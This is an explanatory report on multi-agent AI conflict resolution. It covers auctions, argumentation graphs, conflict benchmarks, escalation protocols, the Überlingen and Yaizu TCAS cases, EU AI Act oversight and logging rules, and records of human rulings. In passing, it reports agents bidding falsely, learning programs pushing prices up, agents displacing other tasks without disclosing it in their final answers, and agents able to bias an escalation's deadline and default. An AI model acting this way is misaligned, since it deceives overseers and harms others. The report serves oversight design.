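The companion paper, *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026), measures the effect in simulation. The researchers added one dependency to a tree-shaped network of 90 agents, making two groups overlap. At high load, the simple rule then missed the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds, compared with none on the tree. The losses were small, since even the worst of 2,000 rounds reached 95.3% of the best value. The researchers also searched for profitable false bids at 20 combinations of agent numbers and capacity. They found none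 on the tree, but on the network with overlapping groups they found some at 13 of the 20, exactly the combinations where the simple rule had missed the best allocation.

These results apply to the VCG auction. The researchers also tested a more practical market, which adjusts its prices 15 times and then gives priority to the agents that report the largest benefit. A tree-shaped network didn't make this market truthful, since agents could profit from false reports at 12 of the 20 combinations, most often by overstating their values by 10–30%.

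Constraints can also complicate allocation. When the researchers imposed a joint budget on two services run by different organisations, the simple rule began to fail on the tree, in 14.4% of rounds. Giving each organisation its own share of the budget restored the best allocation but usually reduced how much work the market accepted.

An integrator, which can be a company or a program, resolves a tangle by managing the tangled part internally and selling the result as one package with a stated capacity. With an integrator, the simple rule again found the best allocation of what was on offer. The median delay fell by 17%, but mainly because the integrator held capacity in reserve and the market accepted about 19% less work.

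#### Agents that return and learn

*Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* guarantees truthful bidding only within a single round. The guarantee assumes that an agent cares only about its gain in that round, but an agent that returns every few seconds might accept a loss now to influence later prices.

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that in a simple market with two sellers, certain learning programs can drive prices arbitrarily high, even though ordinary competition would limit them. The programs do this without an agreement to collude, each using a standard kind of learning that minimises regret about past choices. As the title indicates, programs cannot collude in this way if they avoid dominated actions, those worse than some alternative whatever the rival does.

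Prices may also fail to settle. *Bring Your Own Objective* (2026) describes auctions for links in a data-centre network, where bidders adapt to past prices and so change future ones. If they adapt too fast or all at once, prices can swing back and forth. The system therefore limits how often bidders may change their strategy and smooths the prices they learn from. The paper does not claim that prices settle for every learning method bidders might use.

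### Deciding by argument

A price shows who was willing to pay most, but a safety inspector may need to know why one demand prevailed over another. In a formal theory of argumentation that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, a graph contains arguments as points and attacks between them as arrows. A program can work out which arguments stand:

1. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks.
2. It rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks.
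3. It accepts any argument whose attackers it has all rejected, and returns to step 2 until nothing changes.

*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language-model agents that draft requirements for new software, with each agent representing one quality, such as safety or efficiency. In its example of a self-driving car, the safety agent requires 500 milliseconds to verify the combined sensor data, but the efficiency agent requires the data within 30 milliseconds. ArgRE turns the negotiation into a graph using three fixed patterns. A critique attacks the proposal it criticises, and a refined proposal attacks both the original proposal and the critique.

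The exchange could go like this:

- **Proposal:** spend 500 milliseconds verifying the data.
- **Critique:** the car must plan its next move before that.
- **Refinement:** run a quick check within 30 milliseconds and the full verification in the background.

No argument attacks the refinement, so the program accepts it and rejects the other two. Anyone who later asks why the 500-millisecond limit was removed can follow the arrows back to the objection.

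A weakness of these patterns is that a refinement automatically defeats the critique, even if it doesn't address the objection. The program checks how the arguments relate to one another but doesn't check whether they are true. If the safety agent had merely reworded its proposal, the graph would look the same and the program would accept the new wording. The efficiency agent would have to object again, and its new objection would win unless somebody attacked it.

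Two arguments can also attack each other, as when the safety and efficiency agents each reject the other's limit. The procedure above then accepts neither. A more permissive version of the theory allows two acceptable sets, one with each limit, and someone has to choose between them. In ArgRE's default setting, where agents negotiate in pairs, the graphs contained no such loops, but loops appeared when Cheng and colleagues allowed attacks between arguments from different pairs.

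Cheng and colleagues tested ArgRE on five case studies. Independent evaluators gave its justifications an average rating of 4.32, compared with 3.07 for a system that merged the agents' demands without formal argument. ArgRE's requirements also covered 84.7% of the mandatory points in the relevant standards, against about 48% for other systems. The requirements matched the agents' original intent equally well with and without the argument graph, so the graph mostly improved the explanation of decisions. By the researchers' own measure, the trails from accepted requirements to their origins were on average only 40.9% complete, although they promise a complete trail for every requirement.

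### Disputes about facts

Bargaining is the wrong method when agents disagree about a fact. Suppose one agent reports that a new version of a website is working and wants to send visitors to it, while another reports that it is failing. An arbiter has to check the website, because there is no sensible midpoint between the two reports and a high bid doesn't make either one true.

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) tests this ability with 600 tasks in which other agents give outdated reports, issue contradictory instructions or compete for files and permissions. The tested agent learns that the claims conflict but not which is right. It has to find the evidence that settles the conflict, which in 346 tasks appears only in an image, such as a screenshot of a dashboard. It usually then has to fix the problem, for instance by restoring an earlier configuration. It passes only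 if it meets every requirement of the task, from checking the evidence to releasing shared locks.

Lai and colleagues tested 15 models. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, at 28.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at about 25%. Astra averaged 26 steps per task, more than the usual limit of 20, so the comparison may favour it. Raising the limit from 20 steps to 40 increased Gemini 3.8 Flash's pass rate from 12.8% to 29.2%.

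The low pass rates partly reflect the strict scoring. Astra met about two-thirds of the individual requirements, and each task had between five and six on average. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed only 14% of the tasks.

Stronger models usually inspected the images, while weaker ones more often followed the misleading reports. More reasoning before each action barely helped the best models, and it harmed Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose pass rate fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got stuck in repetitive loops and ran out of steps.

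Lai and colleagues also found that agents passed 11.0% of tasks that required them to resolve a conflict and 28.1% of tasks that only required them to investigate it. In a control group of scenarios that required only investigation throughout, tasks at the same points in the sequence had nearly equal pass rates. After adjusting for this group, Lai and colleagues estimated that having to resolve the conflict lowered the pass rate by 18.2 percentage points.

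This evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. The comparison rests on 20 scenarios, and by the exact test, a difference this large would arise by chance 5.2% of the time, just above the customary limit of 5%. The penalty in the share of individual requirements met was only 7.9 points and could easily be due to chance. The comparison also can't establish that agents are good at noticing conflicts, because the instructions pointed the conflicts out.

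Language models generated the tasks, and a language model graded about two-thirds of the requirements. The conflicting agents existed only as messages and files, so the tested agent could not question them.

The clearest failures came at the end of the tasks and were identified without relying on a language model's grading. Agents failed 58–72% of the closing actions, such as releasing a lock or handing a task to another agent. They also failed 83–97% of the requirements to act within a set time, for example before a permission expired. Leases would limit the damage from locks that agents fail to release.

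## Passing a conflict to a person, and whose instruction prevails

The system escalates a conflict to a person when precedence rules, calculation and negotiation have all failed to resolve it, or when no program has the authority to decide it. The person has to receive the case in time, and everyone involved has to know whose instruction to follow if the person and an automated system disagree.

### From the trigger to the answer

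Two designs from June 2026 cover different parts of an escalation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a component that checks agents' plans and actions against a company's policy and can interrupt them in six ways. One of these, "escalate", takes as inputs the agent's current state, information about the case and the authority that should decide, and the agent waits for the authority's answer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) defines standard messages for work that people and agents share. An agent can use one message to decline to decide and another to ask a person a question with a time limit.

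In Tallam's example, a plan triggers an escalation when its risk exceeds the threshold for the person who started the task. In CHAP, an agent can start the escalation itself by declaring that it abstains and giving a reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. A declared abstention is more useful than silence, which could also mean that the agent has crashed.

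Abstention works only if the agent notices the problem and chooses to stop. In ClashBench, agents often interfered even after recognising a conflict. A system therefore also needs triggers that don't depend on the agent's judgement, such as two opposite commands to one device or an action that nobody can undo. Tallam sorts actions by whether the system can reverse their effects, and requires explicit authorisation for those it can't, such as sending an email.

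A trigger based on an agent's confidence is less reliable. Shahid and colleagues' sample policy sends work to full review when confidence is below 0.70 and to a spot check when it is below 0.85. But this score comes from the model itself, and they don't claim that scores from different models are comparable. Work scored 0.85 by one model could contain more errors than work scored 0.70 by another. The policy also sends all highly critical work to full review, regardless of confidence.

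The arbiter should have authority over everything that the conflict affects. If the cost agent and the power-cut agent disagree about a battery, a finance manager may not be entitled to accept a higher risk of a blackout. AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*, guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud service, places an arbiter agent between the other agents. It handles only their conflicts, and passes those it can't resolve to a person. In CHAP, a group can decide by quorum, unanimity or weighted vote, for example when a customer credit exceeds a single reviewer's authority. A vote spreads the responsibility but takes longer.

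The arbiter needs to see both proposed actions, the objective behind each, the evidence, any changes already under way and what will happen if the arbiter doesn't answer. In Tallam's example, the approver receives a summary of the plan. If one of the conflicting agents writes that summary, the other agent's claim may be left out. A separate program should compile the facts from commands and measurements and label each agent's estimate of its own loss as a claim.

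The disputed action has to stop while the arbiter decides, but an idle battery supplies no power in the expensive hour and gains no charge for a power cut. A suspended agent may also hold a lock that others need. The situation can also change during the wait, so that an operator approves a discharge when the battery is already nearly empty. In HearthNet, leases become invalid when the recorded state changes. The system can attach the same condition to a person's approval and check again if the state has changed.

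### If no one answers

Tallam's "escalate" has no deadline, although two of the other interruptions can have one. An agent could therefore wait indefinitely for an absent approver. A designer who uses "escalate" should add a time limit and name a second arbiter or a fallback action.

CHAP's timed question includes a deadline and a default. In one example, an agent that answers employees' questions can't tell whether parental leave for adoption follows the same rules as for birth. It asks the personnel department to choose between "yes", "no" and "case by case" by 5 p.m. If nobody replies, "case by case" applies. This is a sensible default because the agent then promises the employee nothing that the company might have to take back.

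In that example, however, the agent supplies the options, the deadline and the default, so an agent with a stake in the conflict could set a short deadline and a default that favours its own objective. The operator should fix both in advance for each type of conflict. The default should usually be the action that is easiest to reverse, which isn't always to do nothing. For example, a heating agent that gets no answer on a freezing night should run the heating enough to keep the pipes from bursting.

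Neither design comes with evidence on how well people would handle the cases passed to them. Tallam tested the core of the policy engine, which reaches a decision in a few millionths of a second, but not a complete system with live agents. Shahid and colleagues offer a draft with two working implementations and list trials across different sectors as future work.

### When a person's attention is worth the cost

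A person's review costs attention and delay, so it has to prevent enough harm to be worthwhile. Let *p*(system) be the probability that the system decides a case wrongly, *p*(person) the probability that the arbiter does, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of attention and delay. The expected cost is *p*(system) × *L* without escalation and *p*(person) × *L* + *c* with it. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when:

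[*p*(system) − *p*(person)] × *L* > *c*

Suppose the system is wrong in 4% of cases, the person is wrong in 1%, and each review costs 60. Review breaks even when a mistake would cost 60 / 0.03 = 2,000. If a mistake would cost 1,000, review saves 30 on average and costs 60, so the system should decide alone. If a mistake would cost 10,000, review saves 300 on average, so the person should decide.

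The break-even loss depends heavily on the person's error rate, and rises to 6,000 if that rate is 3% instead of 1%. If the person is wrong as often as the system, no loss is large enough to justify escalation. The calculation therefore has to include how well people review machine advice, since an operator can't assume that a person improves every decision.

Average error rates can also mislead. If about one case in six is unusual, a system with an average error rate of 4% might be wrong in 1% of routine cases and 20% of unusual ones. If a human reviewer is wrong in 1% of both kinds, review is never worthwhile for routine cases, but it is for unusual cases where an error would cause a loss of about 316 or more. A review trigger that separates the two kinds saves more than a single threshold for all cases.

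### How the queue grows

The cost of delay depends on how many other cases are waiting. Suppose one arbiter can settle 12 cases an hour, so that each takes 5 minutes of work on average. If cases arrive at random and the work on each varies randomly (in queueing theory, with exponentially distributed gaps and working times), the average time from arrival to decision is:

time in hours = 1 / (capacity per hour − arrivals per hour)

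| Arrivals per hour | Average time per case | Cases that miss a 30-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 9 | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 11 | 60 minutes | 61% |

Two more cases an hour triple the average time, although the arbiter still has spare capacity in theory. At 12 or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing. The last column assumes that the arbiter takes cases in order and finishes even the late ones. At 11 arrivals an hour, the default would decide most of the cases the operator meant for a person.

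Longer waits raise the threshold for passing a conflict to a person. Suppose a review costs 20 for attention plus 2 for each minute until the decision. At 9 arrivals an hour, the decision takes 20 minutes, so the review costs 20 + 2 × 20 = 60 and the break-even loss is 2,000. At 11 arrivals, the decision takes 60 minutes, so the cost rises to 140 and the break-even loss to about 4,700. A busy arbiter should therefore receive only the more serious cases, which also shortens the queue.

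A second arbiter on the same queue would cut the average time at 11 arrivals from an hour to just over 6 minutes. Preventing the conflicts may be cheaper. AWS recommends tracking how often conflicts occur, how long arbitration takes and how many cases go to a person, and redesigning the coordination between the agents that conflict most. Adding arbiters does not help when the whole conflict lasts less than a minute, as it can between two aircraft.

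### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two planes died: 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev, and the two pilots of the Boeing. The account below follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident bureau.

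#### How the warning systems coordinate

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. Each device queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radios that reply automatically with data such as altitude. It recalculates every second how soon the aircraft will be closest. At the altitude of these two flights, it warns the pilots of traffic about 48 seconds before that point. About 35 seconds before it, if the aircraft would pass too close, the device issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend.

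The two TCAS devices coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". The device that chooses first sends the other a message that rules out the same direction. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher identification number switches. The pilots must then climb or descend as instructed, normally at 1,500 feet per minute. If that isn't enough, TCAS calls for 2,500.

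#### What happened

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet under the control of a centre in Zurich run by the Swiss company Skyguide. One controller was handling all the centre's traffic from two workstations with different radio frequencies because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. Technicians' work on the radar system had also switched off the visual collision alert on his screen. Nobody had told him the alert was off, and the system did not indicate it.

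Controllers in Karlsruhe received a collision alert about two minutes before the crash. They tried 11 times to phone Zurich, but the direct lines were out of service for most of that time, and the calls that got through went unanswered. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they couldn't reach.

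The Zurich controller was occupied with a delayed Airbus on the other frequency and noticed the danger late:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic. |
| 43 | The controller begins an order to the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew has just begun to descend. The Boeing's captain follows the advisory. |
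| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order. He then places the other aircraft on the right, although it is on the left. |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't notice the message. |
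| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot points this out too. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

Either instruction to descend would probably have prevented the collision if the other aircraft had stayed level. Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet by the time their paths crossed, so one would have passed about that far beneath the other. The controller's order was late, but it was fatal because it sent the Tupolev down, the same direction TCAS had assigned to the Boeing.

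The controller did not know about the advisories. TCAS did not transmit them to the ground, so he depended on the pilots' radio reports. The Tupolev's crew reported nothing, and part of the Boeing's message coincided with a call from the Airbus. TCAS also had no information about the controller's order. When the controller saw the Tupolev descending, he believed he had solved the problem and returned to the Airbus.

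#### The rules in force

The two crews worked under different instructions. BFU found the international and national rules unclear, incomplete and partly contradictory:

| Document | What it provided |
|---|---|
| Technical guidance of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency | Pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. |
| ICAO's procedures for pilots | Advisories assist pilots, who keep full authority to choose how to resolve a conflict. |
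| ICAO's procedures for controllers | Once a pilot reports following an advisory, the controller must not try to change the flight path. |
| Leaflet from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (1998) | Pilots should follow the advisory if it conflicts with a controller's order. |
| The Boeing operator's manual | Pilots must never manoeuvre against an advisory. |
| The Tupolev's flight manual | Looking out and carrying out controllers' orders are the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS is an additional aid. |

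The Tupolev's crew had reason to obey the controller, since their manual gave him the highest priority, and the Boeing's crew had equally good reason to obey TCAS. The crews were following different precedence rules, and such a rule works only if everyone affected uses the same one.

#### What changed

Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory unless complying would be too dangerous, even if a controller gave a contrary order before, during or after it. In 2004 BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to an advisory, and that ICAO should develop a way to send advisories to controllers automatically. ICAO amended its rules so that pilots must follow an advisory when it conflicts with a controller's order.

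BFU also asked the Swiss authorities to ensure that at least two controllers were on active duty at all times. It wanted the collision alert system to show when it was unavailable, and to sound each alert until the controller acknowledged it. It also wanted calls to switch automatically to the backup phone system if the main one failed.

The TCAS software also changed. The version on both aircraft could already reverse an advisory, but it did not do so as they descended together. A later version, 7.1, checks whether an aircraft is complying with its advisory and, if it is not, can reverse the other aircraft's. In a case like this, it could have instructed the Boeing to climb. European rules required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015.

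#### Who was held responsible

BFU's task was to prevent future accidents, and by law its investigations do not determine blame or liability. It nevertheless named the late order and the Tupolev's descent as immediate causes, and Skyguide's staffing as one of the underlying causes. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the report criticized Skyguide most, and Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

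In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide. It gave three of them suspended prison sentences, fined the fourth and acquitted four other employees. In 2006, a German court had ruled that Germany was liable to the Tupolev's airline because the country had handed control of its airspace to a foreign company without a valid legal basis. Germany appealed and later settled. The controller never stood trial; a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in 2004.

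### The near miss over Japan

On 31 January 2001, seventeen months before Überlingen, a similar conflict nearly caused a far larger disaster when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying a total of 677 people approached each other near the city of Yaizu. ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) recounts that a controller ordered a climbing Boeing 747 to descend just as TCAS instructed it to climb and the other aircraft, a DC-10, to descend. The DC-10's crew followed TCAS and the 747's crew followed the controller, so both descended.

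The controller, a trainee, had meant the order for the DC-10 but had called the 747's flight number. If the order had gone to the DC-10, it would have matched that aircraft's advisory. The 747's captain could see the DC-10 and judged that descending was safer. He also assumed that the controller had taken the whole situation into account. The Tupolev's instructor later made a similar assumption.

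Visibility was excellent, but the investigators considered it practically impossible to judge another aircraft's movement by eye at that speed and height until it was very close. At the last moment, the DC-10 pulled up and the 747 descended more steeply, passing an estimated 130 feet below it. The 747's sudden movement injured 100 people on board. If its crew had followed the first advisory, the 747 would have been at about 37,800 feet when the aircraft were closest, higher than the DC-10 was when it began to descend.

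The investigators identified the problem more than a year before the Überlingen collision. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) described an interim report from June of that year, which blamed mix-ups in communication and a manoeuvre that contradicted the warning system's instruction, and recommended a study of how pilots react to such warnings. The investigators also asked for international rules giving the warning system priority over the controller, but Fullbrook (2002) reported this only after the collision.

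The Japanese authorities focused more on the responsibility of pilots and controllers than the Swiss court did. Police accused the captain and two controllers of professional negligence, according to Mainichi Shimbun's *JAL pilot, 2 controllers face charges over near-miss* (2003). Prosecutors charged only the controllers (the trainee and his supervisor), and in 2010 Japan's Supreme Court upheld their suspended prison sentences.

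### When the person should prevail

Aviation does not rank machines above people in general. Controllers keep aircraft apart for nearly all of every flight. Their authority over an aircraft lapses when it leaves its assigned path to follow an advisory, and returns when the controller acknowledges that it is back on that path or has a new one. Pilots may refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, but they may not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the one advised.

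That last restriction matters wherever two automated systems act as a pair. Suppose one battery charges while another discharges to keep a power line within its limit. An operator who reverses only one of them could overload the line, even if the new command would be harmless by itself. The operator's screen should show that the two actions are linked, and the override should stop or change both.

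An automated instruction has the best claim to prevail when several conditions hold:

- A person has too little time to understand the case, decide and pass on the decision.
- The system has more recent information about the danger than the person.
- Its action depends on a matching action by another system.
- Tests and experience show that it makes fewer mistakes than people in that particular situation.

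TCAS met these conditions at Überlingen. It recalculated the danger every second, while BFU later recommended that Swiss radar displays update at least every 8 seconds. The controller's order alone took nearly 8 seconds to transmit.

Lack of time does not by itself justify giving software priority over people. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The crews had little time and needed to overrule the software, but they failed to regain control, and 346 people died. Giving that software priority would have made its error impossible to correct. An operator should therefore give software priority only for a narrow task and with good evidence that it is reliable, and should leave people a way to override it when its inputs are wrong.

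A person should prevail when there is time to examine the case, or when the person knows something that the system doesn't, such as that a sensor is broken or a storm is coming. A person should also prevail on questions that the agents' objectives leave open. For example, neither battery agent can learn from its data whether a town should pay more for electricity to reduce the risk of a blackout. Even a very low error rate doesn't give an agent a better claim to decide this, because the dispute is about what counts as an error.

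### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
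- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The obligations for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI in certain regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment or safety components in the electricity supply, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as machinery. An agent that only books meeting rooms would normally fall under neither category.

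The Act leaves civil aviation largely to separate aviation rules, so Article 14 would not govern TCAS directly, but Überlingen is still a useful test of the Act's approach. The Act requires that people overseeing a system be able to notice malfunctions, and a controller who could do so would have known that his visual collision alert was off. It also requires deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Überlingen controller lacked that support because he was covering two workstations alone with failing telephones.

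The power to override TCAS did not help the Tupolev's crew, who could disregard it and did. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but not that their instruction always prevail, so it seems compatible with a rule against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS instruction. The pilots keep control of the aircraft, and the rule limits how they should use it. A stricter reading is possible, because the article refers to overriding the output "in any particular situation". But under the same article, the measures depend on the risks and the context, and their purpose is to protect health and safety. A right to reverse one half of a coordinated manoeuvre would work against that purpose.

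Article 14 gives less guidance when several systems or several people are involved. It deals with a person who oversees one system, and doesn't establish whether a controller's order prevails over a pilot's decision. Its rule on remote biometric identification generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but this doesn't settle which order prevails when two people give contrary ones. The article also sets no deadline for an arbiter's answer and no limit on the number of cases per arbiter.

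A safe halt is difficult to ensure for the same reason. Switching off TCAS 30 seconds before a collision would leave both aircraft on course to collide. When agents share equipment, the provider of one may not know what state is safe for the others. The deployer that combines them has to work this out, for example by testing whether the grid stays within its limits when one battery agent stops and the other keeps running.

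## What to record about a human ruling, and how to protect the record

An auditor, an insurer or the next shift may later need to know what an operator decided when overruling two battery agents, and why. A ruling record is a stored account of what was in dispute, what the arbiter decided, who the arbiter was and what reasons they gave. Shahid and colleagues observe that companies often leave such decisions in application code, chat threads and ticket comments, or don't record them at all.

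### One ruling, field by field

Suppose the cost agent wants to discharge a battery on a stormy evening and the power-cut agent wants to charge it. The system passes the conflict to the operator on duty. With invented figures, the complete record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Competing proposals | Cost agent: discharge at 300 kilowatts for an hour. Power-cut agent: charge at 300 kilowatts for an hour. |
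| State each agent saw | Both: battery 60% full. Cost agent: high electricity price, weather forecast from noon. Power-cut agent: storm warning from 17:40. |
| Options and recommendation shown | Discharge, discharge at half power, hold or charge. The system recommended half power. |
| Arbiter and authority | Operator 14, on duty. May set reserves for up to four hours under version 7 of the reserve policy. |
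| Decision | Hold the battery at 60% until 22:00 unless the grid fails. |
| Reason | "Storm due at 20:00. Cost agent's forecast is out of date." |
| Time taken | Conflict detected at 18:00:05, case on screen at 18:01:00, decision at 18:03:30. |
| Action executed | Controller blocked both commands at 18:03:32. Meter read 0 kilowatts at 18:03:40. |
| Result | Power cut from 20:50 to 21:30. The battery kept the pumping station running. Savings lost: about €60. |

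The record has to include the information each agent received, even if it was wrong. If the record contained only the true state of the grid at 18:00, a reviewer would conclude that the cost agent had ignored a storm warning. In fact the agent never received the warning, so the operator needs to repair the data feed and does not need to change the agent's objective.

The options offered matter for a similar reason. An operator who chose "hold" against the system's recommendation made a different kind of decision from one whose screen offered only "hold". The safest method is to store the exact text or image that the person saw. *chap-ag2*, the PyPI page for a software package that shows agents' messages to a human reviewer, describes a fault that the developers have since fixed. Earlier versions showed only a message's text, so when a message consisted of a tool command, the reviewer saw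 no text, but approving the message still ran the command. Without a record of what the reviewer saw, a log of those approvals could have been accurate in every other field and still not shown that nobody had reviewed the commands.

The authority field needs to state the arbiter's powers at the time of the ruling, because roles and policies change. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, guidance from an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends instead a named reviewer, the reviewer's decision authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

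Recording two times is better than recording one, because it separates the wait in the queue from the time the operator had the case on screen. Here, the case waited 55 seconds between detection and display, and was then on screen for 150 seconds. If an arbiter approves a three-page case in two seconds, they probably did not read it. A long time is harder to interpret, because the arbiter may have been thinking about the case or doing something else.

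The action taken can differ from the decision. In the 5G experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the detector logged requests that the base station then rejected, so a record should include a measurement of what happened as well as the command. The result comes hours later and belongs in a separate entry linked to the first, so that nobody can rewrite the reason with hindsight. If the storm had missed the town, holding the battery could still have been the right decision at 18:03. Nobody can record what would have happened under the other options.

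A program should fill in most of these fields from commands and measurements, so that the arbiter only has to choose an option and give a reason. The agents' own accounts are a poor substitute because agents in ClashBench often displaced another task without mentioning it in their final answer.

In the earlier queueing example with 9 arrivals an hour, spending one extra minute per case to write a reason would cut the arbiter's capacity from 12 cases an hour to 10 and triple the average time to a decision, from 20 minutes to 60. A short menu of reasons for routine cases, with free text for unusual ones, saves most of that minute. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a shorter list from the AI systems standard of OWASP, a software security organisation: the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome of the decision. With only those fields, a reviewer could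 see that operator 14 held the battery at 18:03, but not that the cost agent had an old forecast.

### How CHAP records an override

CHAP, the protocol with the timed questions, also has a format for overrides. When a person changes an agent's proposal before it takes effect, the override record contains:

- a reference to the original version, with a hash (a short code calculated from its content)
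- the changes, as a list of operations such as "replace" or "add", each with its place in the document
- the resulting version
- the reviewer and the time
- a rationale in the reviewer's own words
- tags for sorting and counting
- references to the policies that applied
- a flag for whether the person kept the agent's intent or replaced it

For the battery, the list of changes would have one operation, which replaces a discharge rate of 300 kilowatts with 0. A program can count such operations across thousands of rulings, which it could hardly do with chat messages.

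CHAP is meant for work among several people and several agents, but each override record covers one original version and one reviewer. It therefore lacks some of what a conflict between agents requires. Part of the missing information is elsewhere in CHAP's log:

| Ruling record | CHAP's override record | Elsewhere in CHAP's log |
|---|---|---|
| Competing proposals | One original version | The rival proposal, if the operator files it under the same task |
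| State each agent saw | No field | Citations of the data an agent used, with hashes |
| Options and recommendation | No field | Options of a timed question |
| Arbiter and authority | Reviewer and policies | Reviewer's role and permissions |
| Decision | Changes and resulting version | – |
| Reason | Rationale and tags | – |
| Time taken | Time of decision | Time of the request for review |
| Action and result | No field | Later entries for the tasks that carry out the decision |

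An operator could therefore assemble most of a ruling record from CHAP's log, but would have to add the rival proposal and what the arbiter saw on screen.

The intent flag is the most original part of the format. Shahid and colleagues intend it to distinguish an agent that reaches the right decision but expresses it badly from one that reaches the wrong decision. In one of their examples, a law partner raises the limit on a client's liability from 12 months' fees to 24. The flag is "false" because the partner has substituted a different decision.

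Other cases are less clear, such as one where a reviewer softens the tone of a reply to a customer with a damaged order and adds that she has requested a goodwill credit. The flag is "true", although the customer may now receive money that the agent did not offer. Shahid and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of the flag open, so two reviewers could mark the same edit differently. Defaults can also distort the counts, because when a developer's code records an override made in another program, chap-ag2 marks the intent as kept unless the developer changes the setting.

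#### Evidence of use

CHAP is a draft by the company Brightbeam AI, and no standards body has adopted it. Shahid and colleagues describe version 0.2 as suitable for experiments and early pilots. Both implementations in their paper come from the project itself, and they name an implementation by an independent team as a next step. The paper also illustrates CHAP with twelve situations, from a lone developer to a drug factory. The figures in these examples, such as 31 false alarms from a code-review program, are not trial results.

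The public record since then shows continued development but no named users. AIODP's *Brightbeam AI open-sources CHAP* (2026) announced the release in June without mentioning a customer. AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe's *Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) advertised a September conference talk by Shahid on lessons from building the software, not from deploying it. Rosenberg, White and Jennings's *CHEQ* (2025) had earlier proposed a protocol for people to confirm agents' decisions, but the Internet-Draft expired in April 2026. An organisation that adopts CHAP now should therefore keep its records in a form it can export if the protocol changes or disappears.

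### Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act, one of three provisions on logs of high-risk systems, requires that such a system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must make it possible to record events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to monitoring it after it goes on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

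Article 19 requires providers to keep any of these logs that are under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Six months may be too short for a battery operator, since a dispute over a power cut or a worn-out battery can begin years later.

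Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives the same postponed starting dates as for human oversight, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions late technical standards as one reason for changing the rules.

The same law could require logs from only one of the agents in a conflict. In the electricity supply, the Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components. Under the amending law's preamble, a system meant solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency doesn't have a safety function, but one meant to prevent risks to people or property does. The power-cut agent might therefore need logs under Article 12 while the cost agent would not. A deployer that wants to reconstruct a conflict between them should log both.

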